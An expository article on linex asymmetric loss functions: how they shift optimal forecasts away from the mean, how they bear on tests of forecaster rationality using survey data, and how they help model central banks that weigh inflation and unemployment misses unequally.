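The slope changes when the spread of the errors depends on the predictor. Suppose a bakery's daily sales average 10 + 2x, where x measures advertising, and the errors are normal with variance 1 + 0.5x. If unsold bread costs more than missed sales and a = 1, the best forecast is 9.5 + 1.75x. The linex slope is 1.75, below the least squares slope of 2, because advertising makes sales less predictable as well as higher. If the standard deviation grew in proportion to x instead, the best forecast would be a curve, which a straight line could only approximate.

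A variable can affect the linex forecast even when it has no effect on the mean. In the example with variances of 1 and 4, a predictor that equals 1 in turbulent periods and 0 in calm ones has a least squares coefficient of zero with enough data, but its linex coefficient is −1.5, the difference between the two shifts. If the regression has only an intercept, minimizing linex loss finds the best constant shift, −1.51.

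### Which method makes better use of the data

Dumitrescu and Hansen (2013), in *Parameter Estimation with Out-of-Sample Objective*, compare the two methods by simulation. They draw a sample from a normal distribution with variance 1 and make two forecasts from it. The first shifts the sample mean by half of *a* times the sample variance, and the second is found by minimizing linex loss directly. Both have slightly higher loss than the ideal forecast, which uses the true mean and variance. The table shows the first method's extra loss as a fraction of the second's.

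| Size of a | 100 observations | 1,000 observations | 1,000,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The methods are equally good when the loss is nearly symmetric, and shifting is better when it is not. Direct minimization relies on the average of exp(−ay), which a few extreme observations dominate when a is large. Shifting relies on the fitted mean and variance, which use all the observations more evenly. In large samples the ratio is (τ + τ²/2)/(exp(τ) − 1), which reproduces the last column.

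The difference is greater for regression slopes, because the usual method does not need to estimate a shift for them. With normal errors of constant variance, the variance of the linex slope is (exp(τ) − 1)/τ times that of the least squares slope. This ratio is 1.7 when τ = 1 and 13 when τ = 4.

These ratios don't measure how much either method loses overall. With 100 observations and a = 1, estimation error adds 1.5 per cent to the ideal forecast's loss under the first method and 1.7 per cent under the second, so the choice hardly matters. At a = 3, it adds 6 per cent under the first and 22 per cent under the second.

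Shifting the forecast from the mean by |a|/2 times the variance is only right if the errors are normal. Dumitrescu and Hansen repeat the experiment with a distribution that has a variance of 46.8 and a long lower tail, and with a loss that penalizes low forecasts more heavily, equivalent to a = −0.1. The ideal forecast is 1.92 above the mean, but the normal formula puts it 2.34 above. More data do not remove this discrepancy. With a million observations, the extra loss from shifting is 5,663 times the extra loss from direct minimization.

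That ratio is large mainly because direct minimization has almost no error left. The wrong shift adds only about 0.4 per cent to the ideal forecast's loss. With 100 observations, shifting adds 1.3 per cent and direct minimization adds 0.8 per cent. The mistake would be more serious at larger values of a, where the shape of the tail matters more.

*How should parameter estimation be tailored to the objective?* (Hansen and Dumitrescu, 2020), a later version of the paper, compares the methods on real volatility forecasts. Direct minimization does better when the underlying model is misspecified. With a more flexible model, the likelihood-based method does better, particularly under asymmetric loss. A single model fitted by likelihood can also serve users with different values of a, whereas direct minimization requires a new fit for each value.

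When the errors seem unrelated to the predictors, the forecaster can compromise by taking the slopes from least squares and then choosing the intercept so that exp(aΔᵢ) averages 1 over the sample. The slopes keep their least-squares precision, and the intercept adjustment does not rely on normality.

### Linex loss as an exponential likelihood

Direct minimization can also handle changing volatility without separate models for the mean and variance. Anatolyev (2009), in *Dynamic modeling under linear-exponential loss*, proposes modelling the one expectation that determines the linex forecast.

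Let z = exp(−ay), which is always positive, and let q be the conditional expectation of z. The best forecast is −(1/a) log q. Inserting this forecast into the loss turns exp(aΔ) into z/q, so the loss becomes

b(z/q + log q − log z − 1).

An exponential distribution with mean q has density (1/q)exp(−z/q), whose negative logarithm is z/q + log q. The linex loss here is b times this expression, plus terms that do not involve q. Choosing a model for q by minimizing linex loss is therefore the same as fitting it by maximum likelihood as if z were exponential. The method is called quasi-likelihood because z need not be exponential. Under standard conditions, the estimates are still right in large samples if the model for q is right.

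The equivalence lets forecasters use existing methods for positive series that model each value as its conditional mean times a random factor. A simple model of this kind sets the next q equal to a constant plus multiples of the latest z and the latest q, as GARCH does for the variance.

Anatolyev illustrates the method with growth in US gross national product (GNP) and returns on Treasury bills. To see how it would work for GNP, suppose growth is in per cent per quarter, a = 1, and the next q is 0.05 + 0.2z + 0.6q, with coefficients invented for this example. When q is at its long-run average of 0.25, the growth forecast is 1.39 per cent. If output then falls by 1 per cent in a quarter, z is 2.72 and the next forecast drops to 0.30 per cent. If output instead grows by 3 per cent, z is 0.05 and the forecast rises only to 1.56 per cent. The fall in output moves the forecast much more than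 the strong growth does, which suits a user for whom overestimating growth is the more serious error.

Anatolyev has also studied forecasts that do not assume a particular equation for q. *Kernel estimation under linear-exponential loss* (Anatolyev, 2006) derives the large-sample behaviour of kernel estimates, which give more weight to past cases that resemble the current one. The simplest kernel estimate takes a weighted average of z over the past cases and converts it into a forecast by the same formula.

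### Linex curves as error distributions

Tsionas, in *Linex and double-linex regression for parameter estimation and forecasting*, turns the loss function into a probability distribution for the errors. Taking exp(−loss) and rescaling it so that the total probability is 1 gives, for positive a, the density

(a·bᵇ/Γ(b)) exp(−b(exp(aΔ) − aΔ)),

where Γ is the gamma function. Errors that the loss penalizes heavily are improbable under this density. For fixed a and b, maximum likelihood yields the same coefficients as minimizing linex loss. When b = 1 the density is a reverse Gumbel distribution, and van Eijk and Ghosh (2025), in *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations*, prove the equivalence for that case. It is also Anatolyev's exponential likelihood in another form, because the logarithm of an exponential variable has a reverse Gumbel distribution.

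Tsionas estimates a from the data, so the estimate describes the distribution of the errors, not the loss they cause. In the Bayesian analysis, Tsionas sets b = 1. The density then has a standard deviation of 1.28/a, but its skewness is −1.14 for every positive a, so a larger estimate of a means only that the errors are smaller, not that they are more lopsided. Van Eijk and Ghosh also estimate the parameter, but they reinterpret the forecast as the most probable outcome instead of the value that minimizes expected linex loss.

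Tsionas first applies the method to data on management practices and firms' sales. The least squares coefficient on the management index is 0.076, with a standard error of 0.009. When *a* is fixed at 3, 4 or 5, the coefficient is about 0.07 but no longer statistically significant. The maximum likelihood estimate of *a* is 3.47. Tsionas concludes that there is some doubt about the index's importance.

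The numbers do not support this conclusion well. Linex estimates should approach least squares as a approaches 0, yet the labour coefficient equals the least squares value of 0.287 at a = 5 and is 0.324 at a = 0.1. The standard errors rise with a, although the paper's formula implies they should fall. Both patterns would make sense if the columns of results were in reverse order. A separate Bayesian analysis that estimates a gives a management coefficient of 0.055 with a posterior standard deviation of 0.017, which is still clearly positive.

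The second application is to volatility in Johnson & Johnson's share price. Tsionas fits models to 43,000 price observations from one trading day in October 2010 and forecasts the next 151. The comparison includes a double-linex density, which comes from a loss that rises exponentially on both sides at different rates. The root mean squared error is 0.055 for the conventional forecast, 0.041 for linex and 0.032 for double-linex. The mean absolute errors are 0.067, 0.030 and 0.027, respectively. A mean absolute error cannot exceed the root mean squared error of the same forecasts, so at least one of the conventional forecast's two figures must be wrong.

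Tsionas also compares the models by log predictive score, the sum of the logarithms of the probability densities a model assigned to the actual outcomes, where higher is better. The linex model scores −41,832 and the double-linex model −40,745, compared with −45,813 for the best of three GARCH-type models. The highest-scoring combination of models has weights of 0.52 on double-linex, 0.25 on linex and 0.24 on that GARCH-type model. By this measure, the two linex models describe one day's trading in one share better than the GARCH-type models do. The scores do not measure the linex loss of the forecasts, which would depend on how much an investor stands to lose from overestimating volatility and from underestimating it.

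## Whether biased economic forecasts are irrational

A rational forecaster with linex loss aims away from the mean, so the forecasts are too high or too low on average. Economists have often read such a bias as a sign of irrationality. Many economic models assume rational expectations, under which people use all the information they have and do not keep making the same mistake. Zellner objected in 1986 that a biased forecast may reflect the consequences of errors rather than a misuse of information. Later studies of professional forecasters support his general objection, but linex loss alone does not explain the biases they found.

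### What the usual test assumes

The simplest test is whether a forecaster's average error differs from zero by more than chance would explain. In a common variant, which Mincer and Zarnowitz introduced in 1969, economists regress the outcomes on the forecasts and check whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. They also check whether anything the forecaster knew at the time, such as earlier errors, helps predict later errors.

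These tests assume squared error loss, under which the best forecast is the conditional mean and its error averages zero whatever the forecaster knew. With linex loss and normal outcomes, the best forecast is av/2 below the conditional mean, where v is the conditional variance. If v is constant, the regression has a slope of 1 but an intercept of av/2, and with enough data the test wrongly rejects the forecaster's rationality. The slope can also differ from 1. For example, if a = 1 and the variance of inflation is always 0.4 times its mean, the forecast is 0.8 times the mean and the slope is 1.25. A regression that leaves out the variance is misspecified in such cases, a problem Batchelor and Peel (1998) address in *Rationality testing under asymmetric loss*.

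The test can also pass an irrational forecaster. A forecaster with a = 1 and a variance of 2 should forecast 1 below the mean. If this forecaster overestimates the mean by 1, the two deviations cancel and the errors average zero. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, work out how often each mistake happens under a different asymmetric loss. If the asymmetry is strong enough, the usual test rejects a rational forecaster 90 per cent of the time, and it almost never detects some large biases that come from poor use of information.

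Even with a symmetric loss, forecast errors need not average zero. If the outcome has a skewed distribution, a forecaster who minimizes the expected absolute error reports the median, which differs from the mean. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey, does not specify whether respondents should report a mean, a median or a most likely value.

### Zellner's argument

Zellner's example is the linex forecast from a regression with normal errors. This forecast subtracts an estimate of av/2 from the least squares prediction, where v is the predictive variance and the estimate uses s² in place of σ². The least squares prediction has an average error of zero and s² equals σ² on average, so the expected error of the linex forecast is −av/2.

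Zellner then runs the argument backwards. If a forecaster behaves in this way, the average error over a series of forecasts reveals the asymmetry parameter:

â = −2 × (average error) / (average estimated variance).

This estimator is unbiased, because the least squares errors average zero and are independent of s². Suppose inflation forecasts are 0.5 percentage points too low on average and the variance is 2. Then â = 0.5 per percentage point. If the errors are independent, the standard error of â is roughly 2/√(nv) for n forecasts, or 0.22 with 40 forecasts. Ten years of quarterly data are therefore barely enough to distinguish this forecaster from one with squared error loss.

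Zellner applied the idea to a 1985 study by Victor Zarnowitz, in which almost all the surveyed forecasters underestimated inflation and most overestimated real GNP growth. The estimator gives a positive value of *a* for inflation and a negative one for growth. On this reading, forecasters considered it worse to overpredict inflation than to underpredict it, and worse to underpredict growth than to overpredict it.

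Zellner offered optimal shifting of forecasts only as a possible explanation of the errors. The errors might also be peculiar to the period, or the forecasters might be irrational, and a record of past errors cannot settle which explanation is right. He wanted research on what loss functions forecasters have and how they use them. Zellner's caution was justified, because both biases are towards good news, so wishful thinking would explain them equally well. The fact that so many forecasters erred in the same direction does little to settle the question, because a jump in inflation that nobody foresaw would make everyone's forecast too low at once.

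### Whether some value of a can explain any bias

Zellner's formula gives a value of a for any average error. If the forecasts in the example were 3 points too low instead of 0.5, a would be 3. A critic can fairly object, as far as the average error is concerned, that the theory doesn't explain any bias because it could fit all of them.

One reply is that the required a may not be believable. With a = 3, the loss from overpredicting inflation by one point is nearly eight times the loss from underpredicting it by the same amount. Few forecasters' circumstances would justify that ratio. Elliott and colleagues compare this to the equity premium puzzle in finance, where the risk aversion needed to explain past returns on shares seems implausibly high. But judgments of plausibility differ, and a better reply is that a single a has to explain all of a forecaster's errors, not just their average.

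With normal outcomes, the bias must be proportional to the variance. In a regression of the errors on the variance, the slope should be −a/2 and the intercept zero. The direction of the bias cannot change, because the variance is always positive.

The other restriction does not require normality. The best linex forecast satisfies E[exp(aΔ)] = 1 given everything the forecaster knows, so exp(aΔ) − 1 must be unpredictable from that information. Patton and Timmermann (2005) prove the general result in *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality*. They define the generalized forecast error as the slope of the loss at the realized error, and show that under mild conditions it has mean zero given the forecaster's information, even when the ordinary error does not.

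For any variable z that the forecaster knew, it follows that

E[(exp(aΔ) − 1)z] = 0.

If z is only a constant, there is one equation and one unknown, so the data determine a and leave nothing to test. A second variable adds a second equation, and the same a must satisfy both. Suppose the errors are normal with variance 1, and a forecaster's inflation forecasts are on average 1 point too low after oil prices rise and correct at other times. The errors after oil price rises require a = 2, since exp(−2 + 2²/2) = 1. The remaining errors require a = 0, which corresponds to squared error. No single a fits both, so the forecaster's failure to account for oil prices is not rational under linex loss.

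Anyone who estimates a from these equations has to divide them by a first, because otherwise a = 0 satisfies them for any data. After the division, the expression approaches Δ as a goes to zero, which gives the usual test again. If the test rejects, the forecaster may still be either irrational or rational with a loss other than linex.

### Tests with other asymmetric losses

Elliott and colleagues use the Survey of Professional Forecasters to test forecasts of nominal output growth, which includes inflation. They keep the 108 forecasters who took part in at least 20 quarters. Of these, 90 underpredicted growth on average, and the mean underprediction was 0.6 percentage points a year. The usual regression test rejects rationality at the 5 per cent level for 29 of them.

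Their loss function, which is not linex, multiplies the squared error by α if the forecast is too low and by 1 − α if it is too high, so α = 0.5 gives ordinary squared error. They prefer this form partly because it includes squared error as a regular case, which standard statistical tests can handle. Most estimates of α lie between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, the loss from an overprediction is 1.5 times the loss from an underprediction of the same size, and at α = 0.3 it is 2.3 times.

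They then test whether a single α can satisfy several equations at once, using seven sets of variables such as past errors and past outcomes. When they impose α = 0.5, they reject rationality for between 19 and 56 of the 108 forecasters, depending on the set. When they let each forecaster have a separate α, the rejections mostly fall to about the 5 per cent expected by chance. Two of the sets, for example, give 7 and 5 rejections. The main exception is the set that contains the latest change in the forecast. The 2008 version, *Biases in macroeconomic forecasts*, uses real growth and inflation and also attributes many of the rejections to the assumption of squared error.

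Elliott and colleagues warn that their test has little power in samples this small. A forecaster who wastes information could easily pass it with only 20 or 30 forecasts. The results therefore undermine the earlier evidence of irrationality, but they are not strong evidence that the forecasters are rational.

This asymmetry concerns nominal growth, and its direction can be reconciled with Zellner's reading, in which underpredicting real growth was the more serious error. Nominal growth is roughly real growth plus inflation, so forecasters who overpredict real growth by a little and underpredict inflation by more will underpredict nominal growth.

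Patton and Timmermann study the median forecast in the same survey. They estimate the shape of the loss from the data, using quadratic pieces whose curvature can vary with the size and sign of the error. For inflation between 1983 and 2003, the median forecast was 0.35 points too high on average, a bias far too large to be chance. They would have to reject rationality under squared error, but they do not reject it under the flexible loss (p = 0.80). For nominal output growth between 1968 and 2001, the median forecast was 0.17 points too low on average, and they again do not reject rationality (p = 0.22). However, a loss with three free parameters is hard to reject with only 84 or 133 quarters of data, and the median need not match any one person's forecasts.

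They also test the inflation forecasts without assuming a particular loss function. If only the mean of the outcome's distribution changes over time, any loss that depends only on the error leads to a constant bias. One-quarter-ahead errors should then be uncorrelated over time, even if their average is not zero. They find no sign of changing variance in the inflation errors after 1983 and no significant correlation at lags of up to twelve quarters, so these forecasts pass the test.

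In *Testing Forecast Optimality under Unknown Loss* (2007), Patton and Timmermann reject the rationality of the Federal Reserve's forecasts of output growth if the Fed's loss depends only on the forecast error, as linex loss does. The forecasts are consistent with rationality only if the loss also depends on the state of the economy and penalises overpredictions more than underpredictions, particularly when growth is low. A linex loss could represent this only if its asymmetry parameter *a* changed with the growth rate.

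The loss from a forecast error may also depend on errors in other forecasts. For instance, overestimating a harvest may do more harm when the price forecast is also wrong. Bora, Katchova and Kuethe considered losses of this kind for US Department of Agriculture forecasts in *The Rationality of USDA Forecasts under Multivariate Asymmetric Loss* (2021).

### Linex loss and forecasts of inflation

Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Disagreement and Biases in Inflation Expectations*, test linex itself. They study the 62 forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters who made at least 30 usable one-quarter-ahead inflation forecasts between 1968 and 2004. They define the error as the outcome minus the forecast, so their estimates have the opposite sign in Zellner's convention. The forecasts were about a quarter of a percentage point too low on average. Between 31 and 37 of the 62 had a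 significant bias, depending on whether the comparison uses early or revised inflation figures.

To estimate a, Capistrán and Timmermann fit a GARCH model to inflation, which gives a variance v for each quarter. They then estimate each forecaster's a as the average of −2Δ/v, a version of Zellner's estimator that allows for changing variance. The estimate differs significantly from zero for about half of the forecasters, and some estimates are positive and others negative. They take 1 and −1.5 as representative values. With these values, a one-point error in the worse direction causes 1.95 and 2.7 times the loss of the same error in the other direction, so the theory does not require extreme preferences.

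Several predictions of linex loss hold. When the variance of inflation is high, the average forecast falls further below actual inflation, which implies that a is positive on average, as Zellner suggested. Forecasters also disagree more when the variance is high. Linex loss predicts this because two people with the same information but different values of a should publish forecasts that differ by half the difference in a times the variance. Given the spread of the estimates of a, the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of the forecasts should be a little smaller than the variance of inflation. From 1979 to 2004 the gap and the variance were close, with a correlation of 0.72. This fits linex loss well, but forecasters who rely on different data might also disagree more when inflation is volatile.

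Under linex loss, successive errors should also be positively correlated, because a high variance tends to persist and keeps the bias large. Capistrán and Timmermann find a significant correlation for 43 to 56 per cent of forecasters, always positive. But the predicted correlation can be small. It is only 0.06 in the earlier GARCH example, and in a series of 100 errors it would need to be about 0.2 to be significant. The variance of inflation is more persistent than the variance in that example, which strengthens the predicted correlation, but slow adjustment to news probably explains some of the observed correlation too.

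The evidence for the theory is weaker when they add a constant to the regression of errors on the variance. For a rational forecaster with linex loss and normal outcomes, this constant should be zero. It differs significantly from zero for about a third of the forecasters, and the asymmetry parameter is now significant for only about a quarter.

The clearest failure occurs around 1982. Of 29 forecasters with data from before and after the start of that year, 24 went from underpredicting inflation to overpredicting it. For 13 of them, the bias was significant in both periods. The average variance of inflation fell from 2.28 to 0.75 between the periods, which should have reduced the bias to about a third of its size but could not have reversed it.

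Capistrán and Timmermann therefore add a constant tendency to overpredict, which rational expectations do not explain. The linex shift outweighed this tendency while inflation was volatile, so forecasts were too low, but it became smaller than the tendency once inflation calmed down, and forecasts were then too high. This can make the average error change sign, but the sizes of the errors are hard to match. After 1982 the 13 forecasters' predictions were on average 1.04 points too high. For a given a, that figure determines the constant, which then determines the average error before 1982.

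| a | Constant needed after 1982 | Implied average error before 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.66 too high |
| 1.36 | 1.55 | none |
| 2.4 | 1.94 | 0.80 too low |

The median estimate of a in this group is 0.5 and the largest is 2.4. A forecaster with the median a and the average bias after 1982 should have overpredicted inflation before 1982 as well, but all 13 underpredicted it. Even with the added constant, the model fits only forecasters with a fairly large a or a smaller bias after 1982.

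A simpler explanation is that forecasters were slow to recognise first that inflation had risen and later that it had fallen. Capistrán and Timmermann suggest that the change in the sign of the bias may have been a one-off event. They note that monetary policy changed in the early 1980s and that, within the later period, most forecasters' biases had the same sign before and after 1993. They doubt that learning explains all their results, because its effects should fade in a stable economy, yet disagreement among forecasters rose again after 2000.

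### Costly errors or mistaken beliefs

A forecaster with linex loss who expects 4 per cent inflation with a variance of 2 will forecast 3 per cent if a = 1. A forecaster with squared error loss who wrongly expects 3 per cent will make the same forecast. Patton and Timmermann prove a general version of this equivalence. For a wide class of losses, one can reweight the probabilities of the outcomes so that the errors of the best forecast average zero. Bias from the loss function and bias from mistaken beliefs can therefore look identical in a record of forecasts. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of the forecasters.

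Elliott and colleagues compare forecasters by type of employer, using the Livingston survey, another US survey of economists. Academics should have less reason than bank or industry forecasters to care about the direction of an error, and the estimates of α for academics are closer to 0.5. The joint hypothesis of rationality and symmetric loss is rejected at the 10 per cent level for none of the 6 academics, 1 of the 12 industry forecasters and 6 of the 15 bank forecasters. Differences in how much the direction of an error matters to each group would produce this pattern, although the samples are tiny.

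Experiments can set which error is worse for the person making the estimate. Capistrán and Timmermann cite one by Birnbaum and Stegner in which people estimated the price of a car. Those taking the buyer's side, for whom an overestimate is the costlier error, tended to estimate too low, and those taking the seller's side tended to estimate too high.

They also cite Takatoshi Ito's finding that Japanese exporters expected the yen to fall while importers expected it to rise. They count this as evidence of asymmetric loss, but cautious forecasters would have erred in the opposite direction. Exporters lose when the yen is stronger than they planned for, so an exporter with linex loss would lean towards forecasting a strong yen. Both groups expected the movement that would benefit them, which looks more like wishful thinking.

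Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago attribute the biases in long-run inflation forecasts to forecasters' beliefs. According to Central Banking's *Professional long-run inflation forecasts are flawed*, Jonas Fisher, Leonardo Melosi and Sebastian Rast find that members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters overreact to news and make persistent, predictable errors. Linex loss with a fixed *a* could account for a persistent bias but not for overreaction. Overreaction makes forecasts too high after news of rising inflation and too low after news of falling inflation, whereas linex loss shifts them in the same direction in both cases.

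## Central banks that weigh inflation misses unequally

A central bank, unlike a forecaster, can influence inflation by changing interest rates. Most models of monetary policy give the bank a squared error loss, which treats inflation one point above target as exactly as bad as inflation one point below. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, thought that economists had chosen this form mainly for convenience. In *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998), he observed that a central bank usually draws more political criticism for raising rates early to prevent inflation than for cutting them early to prevent unemployment. If the bank has linex loss instead of squared error loss, the variance term that shifts a forecast away from the mean also shifts average inflation away from the target.

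### Aiming below the target

Suppose a bank can set inflation up to a random shock. It picks a planned rate m, and actual inflation π equals m plus a normal shock with mean zero and variance v. The error in the linex formula is now inflation minus the target π*, so a positive a makes overshooting the costlier miss. The miss π − π* is normal with mean m − π* and variance v, so choosing m is the same problem as choosing the best shift for a sample mean, and the bank should plan for

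m = π* − av/2.

With a target of 2 per cent, a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and a = 1 per percentage point, the bank aims for 1.5 per cent. Inflation then exceeds the target about 31 per cent of the time. The bank's loss is still lowest at exactly 2 per cent, and it would aim for 2 if there were no shocks. Someone looking only at average inflation could easily mistake the bank for one with squared error loss and a target of 1.5 per cent.

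Changes in volatility distinguish the two banks, because only the bank with linex loss aims lower when inflation becomes more volatile. The best-known change in US inflation does not fit this pattern. With a = 1 and a fixed target, the fall in the variance of inflation that Capistrán and Timmermann found after 1982 should have raised average inflation by about three quarters of a point, but average inflation fell. Either the Federal Reserve lowered its target, or something else had been pushing inflation up before then.

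### How fear of unemployment raises inflation

Most central banks also care about unemployment. In the standard model, unemployment averages its natural rate when people correctly anticipate inflation, and it falls below that rate only when inflation is higher than they expected. Robert Barro and David Gordon showed in 1983 that a bank that wants unemployment below the natural rate is tempted to create surprise inflation. The public expects this, so inflation ends up too high and unemployment is no lower. With squared error loss, the problem disappears if the bank aims for the natural rate.

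*A Prudent Central Banker* (Ruge-Murcia, 2002) shows that it does not disappear with linex loss. The central bank's loss in the paper is the sum of a linex loss for inflation, with asymmetry parameter a, and a linex loss for unemployment, with asymmetry parameter γ and weight φ. The scale parameters are 1/a² and 1/γ², so each linex loss, before weighting, approaches half the squared miss as its asymmetry parameter approaches zero.

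To find the equilibrium, suppose the bank considers planning slightly more inflation and takes the public's expectation as given. The marginal cost is the average slope of the inflation loss,

(exp(a(m − π*) + a²v/2) − 1)/a.

If each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by λ points, the marginal benefit is λφ times the average slope of the unemployment loss. When the bank's target is the natural rate and the public has guessed m correctly, this equals

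T = λφ(exp(γ²w/2) − 1)/γ,

where w is the variance of unemployment. Under squared error loss, lower unemployment helps when unemployment is high and does equal harm when it is low, so T is zero. With a positive γ, the help outweighs the harm and T is positive. Setting cost equal to benefit gives average inflation:

m = π* − av/2 + (1/a) log(1 + aT).

The table shows the result for a target of 2 per cent, λ = 0.5, φ = 1 and variances of 1. A zero stands for squared error loss.

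| a (inflation) | γ (unemployment) | Average inflation, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.78 |

The extra inflation in the third row does not reduce average unemployment, which stays at its natural rate. Kiley (2024), in *Monetary Policy, Employment Shortfalls, and the Natural Rate Hypothesis*, finds that in a related model where weak activity does more harm than strong activity, the bank's efforts to avoid shortfalls even make them more frequent once expectations adjust.

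The model has no equilibrium for some parameter values. If a is negative, the loss rises almost linearly when inflation is high, so the marginal cost never exceeds 1/|a|. When T is larger than 1/|a|, the bank always wants more inflation than the public expects. In the example, this happens when a is below about −3.1.

### Commitment and delegation

Nobay and Peel (2003) brought linex loss into this literature in *Optimal Discretionary Monetary Policy in a Model of Asymmetric Central Bank Preferences*. Their model has a supply curve on which surprise inflation raises output. When the bank has linex loss over inflation, inflation averages av/2 below target. Ruge-Murcia credits them with first showing that inflation could end up too low in this kind of model. Economists since Barro and Gordon had worried that it would be too high.

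The usual remedy for excessive inflation is for the bank to commit to a policy in advance, so that it cannot give in to temptation later. Under squared error loss, commitment is clearly better than discretion, where the bank decides afresh each period. In the 1998 version of their paper, Nobay and Peel find that this ranking does not always hold under linex loss. The last row of the table suggests one way it can fail. With commitment, that bank would ignore the temptation to surprise people and aim for 1.5 per cent inflation. Under discretion, its inflation averages 1.78 per cent. Average unemployment is the same in both cases, so a public with squared error loss and a target of 2 per cent would prefer discretion, which brings inflation closer to that target on average.

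A government can also use one bias to cancel another. Suppose squared error loss over unemployment, together with a wish to keep unemployment below the natural rate, would raise inflation by 0.5 points. If the variance of inflation is 1, a central banker whose *a* is about 0.84 would keep average inflation exactly on target. Ruge-Murcia works out such combinations numerically and calls the banker "prudent". But the cancellation depends on the variance. If the variance fell to 0.25, the same banker would let inflation average 0.31 points above target, and the government would need a banker with a different *a*.

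### Average inflation in different countries

The formula for average inflation is nearly linear in the variances of inflation and unemployment, so it can be tested with a linear regression. Ruge-Murcia regresses average inflation in 21 rich countries between 1990 and mid-1999 on each country's two variances. The coefficient on the variance of inflation should be −a/2, and the coefficient on the variance of unemployment should have the same sign as γ.

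The estimate of a is −0.04, with a standard error of 0.14, so he cannot reject squared error loss over inflation. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.25, which excludes an average a of 1. Noise in the estimated variances would tend to pull the estimate towards zero, though, so the interval is probably too narrow. The coefficient on the variance of unemployment is 6.86 and significant at the 10 per cent level, which suggests that central banks fear high unemployment more than low unemployment. To guard against bias from using the same years twice, he also calculates the variances from 1980s data, and the coefficient stays positive but is no longer significant. He describes the results as exploratory.

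Even if the link between unemployment volatility and inflation were firm, it would not show that central banks have a linex loss. Alex Cukierman obtained the same prediction from a model in which the central bank ignores unemployment below the natural rate and has a quadratic loss above it. Stefan Gerlach obtained a similar prediction from a quadratic loss with an output target that varies with supply shocks.

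In *Inflation Targeting under Asymmetric Preferences* (2003), Ruge-Murcia fitted a model of a bank with an inflation target to data for Canada, Sweden and the United Kingdom from 1992 to 2000. For all three, the estimated preference parameter differs significantly from the value that squared error loss implies. This need not contradict the 21-country result, which concerns an average, because individual banks can depart from squared error in different directions. But nine years is a short record, and a run of bad luck that keeps inflation on one side of the target is hard to distinguish from a bank's preference for that side.

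In records that span decades, inflation and its volatility both drift, and two drifting series can appear related when neither affects the other. Doyle and Falk (2009), in *Do asymmetric central bank preferences help explain observed inflation outcomes?*, find that earlier evidence for asymmetric preferences suffers from this problem. Once they correct for it, the volatility of unemployment does not help explain inflation.

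### The Federal Reserve before and after 1979

Interest rates offer another way to infer a central bank's preferences, because a bank that gives recessions more weight than booms should cut rates more in a slump than it raises them in a boom of the same size. Surico (2004), in *Inflation Targeting and Nonlinear Policy Rules*, looks for this pattern in quarterly US data from 1960 to 2003. The central bank in his model has linex losses over inflation and over the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its potential. It also incurs a loss when interest rates move away from their usual level. Here a negative γ means that the bank gives output below potential more weight than output above it.

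The slope of the output loss is (exp(γy) − 1)/γ, where y is the gap, and for small gaps this is about y + γy²/2. An asymmetric bank's interest rate therefore responds to the square of the gap as well as to the gap itself. Surico's rule for the rate that the bank moves towards is

i* + c₁(π − π*) + c₂y + c₃(π − π*)² + c₄y²,

where i* is the usual interest rate. The asymmetry parameters are then a = 2c₃/c₁ and γ = 2c₄/c₂. He estimates the coefficients by the generalized method of moments, which makes the rule's errors as unrelated as possible to information available earlier, here four quarters of past inflation, output gaps and interest rates. He splits the data at the appointment of Paul Volcker as Fed chairman in 1979 and leaves out the following three years, when the Fed temporarily stopped steering by interest rates.

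Before 1979, the asymmetry parameter for output, γ, is −0.29 with a standard error of 0.03, so the Fed's loss from an output shortfall of 2 per cent is about one and a half times its loss from an excess of 2 per cent. The Fed responded at once to such a shortfall by cutting its rate by 0.75 points, but raised it by only 0.42 points for such an excess. The asymmetry parameter for inflation is practically zero. After 1982, neither parameter is significant at the 5 per cent level.

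The rule also yields a figure for average inflation. If the interest rate averages i*, the gap averages zero and inflation enters symmetrically, then averaging the rule over time leaves

average inflation = π* − (c₄/c₁) × variance of the gap.

The last term, the inflation bias, is positive because c₄ is negative. Surico's estimates, in per cent a year, are as follows.

| | 1960–1979 | 1982–2003 |
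|---|---|---|
| Estimated target | 3.61 | 2.77 |
| Inflation bias | 1.11 | 0.32 |
| Implied average inflation | 4.72 | 3.09 |
| Actual average inflation | 4.5 | 2.8 |

The estimate of 1.11 points before 1979 is statistically significant, although its reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small, since the standard errors of the coefficients imply at least 0.2. The later estimate of 0.32 is not significant, and it does not match the formula, which gives about 0.12 with the published coefficients.

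That discrepancy affects Surico's conclusion that the vanishing bias explains more of the fall in inflation than the lower target does. With the published figure, the bias fell by 0.79 points and the target by 0.84, so the conclusion is slightly wrong. With 0.12, the bias fell by about one point and the conclusion holds. Either way, the two changes are of similar size. Studies that assume a linear rule usually find that the target fell by two to three points.

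Dolado, María Dolores and Ruge-Murcia (2002), in *Non-Linear Monetary Policy Rules*, find a nonlinear rule after 1983 but none before 1979, nearly the opposite of Surico's result. They test whether the variance of inflation affects interest rates, as linex loss over inflation predicts, whereas Surico's effect comes from output. Surico suggests that the results differ because their analysis has no output goal. His own estimate of a after 1982 is 0.25, just short of significance, so the two studies disagree less than they first appear to. With a variance of 0.75, an a of 0.25 would lower average inflation by only about 0.1 points.

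### A curved economy or a mistaken bank

A bank with squared error loss can also respond unequally to booms and slumps if the economy is nonlinear. If inflation rises quickly when output is above potential but falls slowly when output is below it, the bank has good reason to react more strongly to booms. Surico tests for such curvature by adding squares and cubes of predicted inflation to a linear equation for US inflation, and finds that the added terms do not significantly improve the equation. This test can easily miss mild curvature. But the usual kind of curvature would produce stronger reactions to booms, and Surico finds stronger reactions to slumps, so it cannot explain his result.

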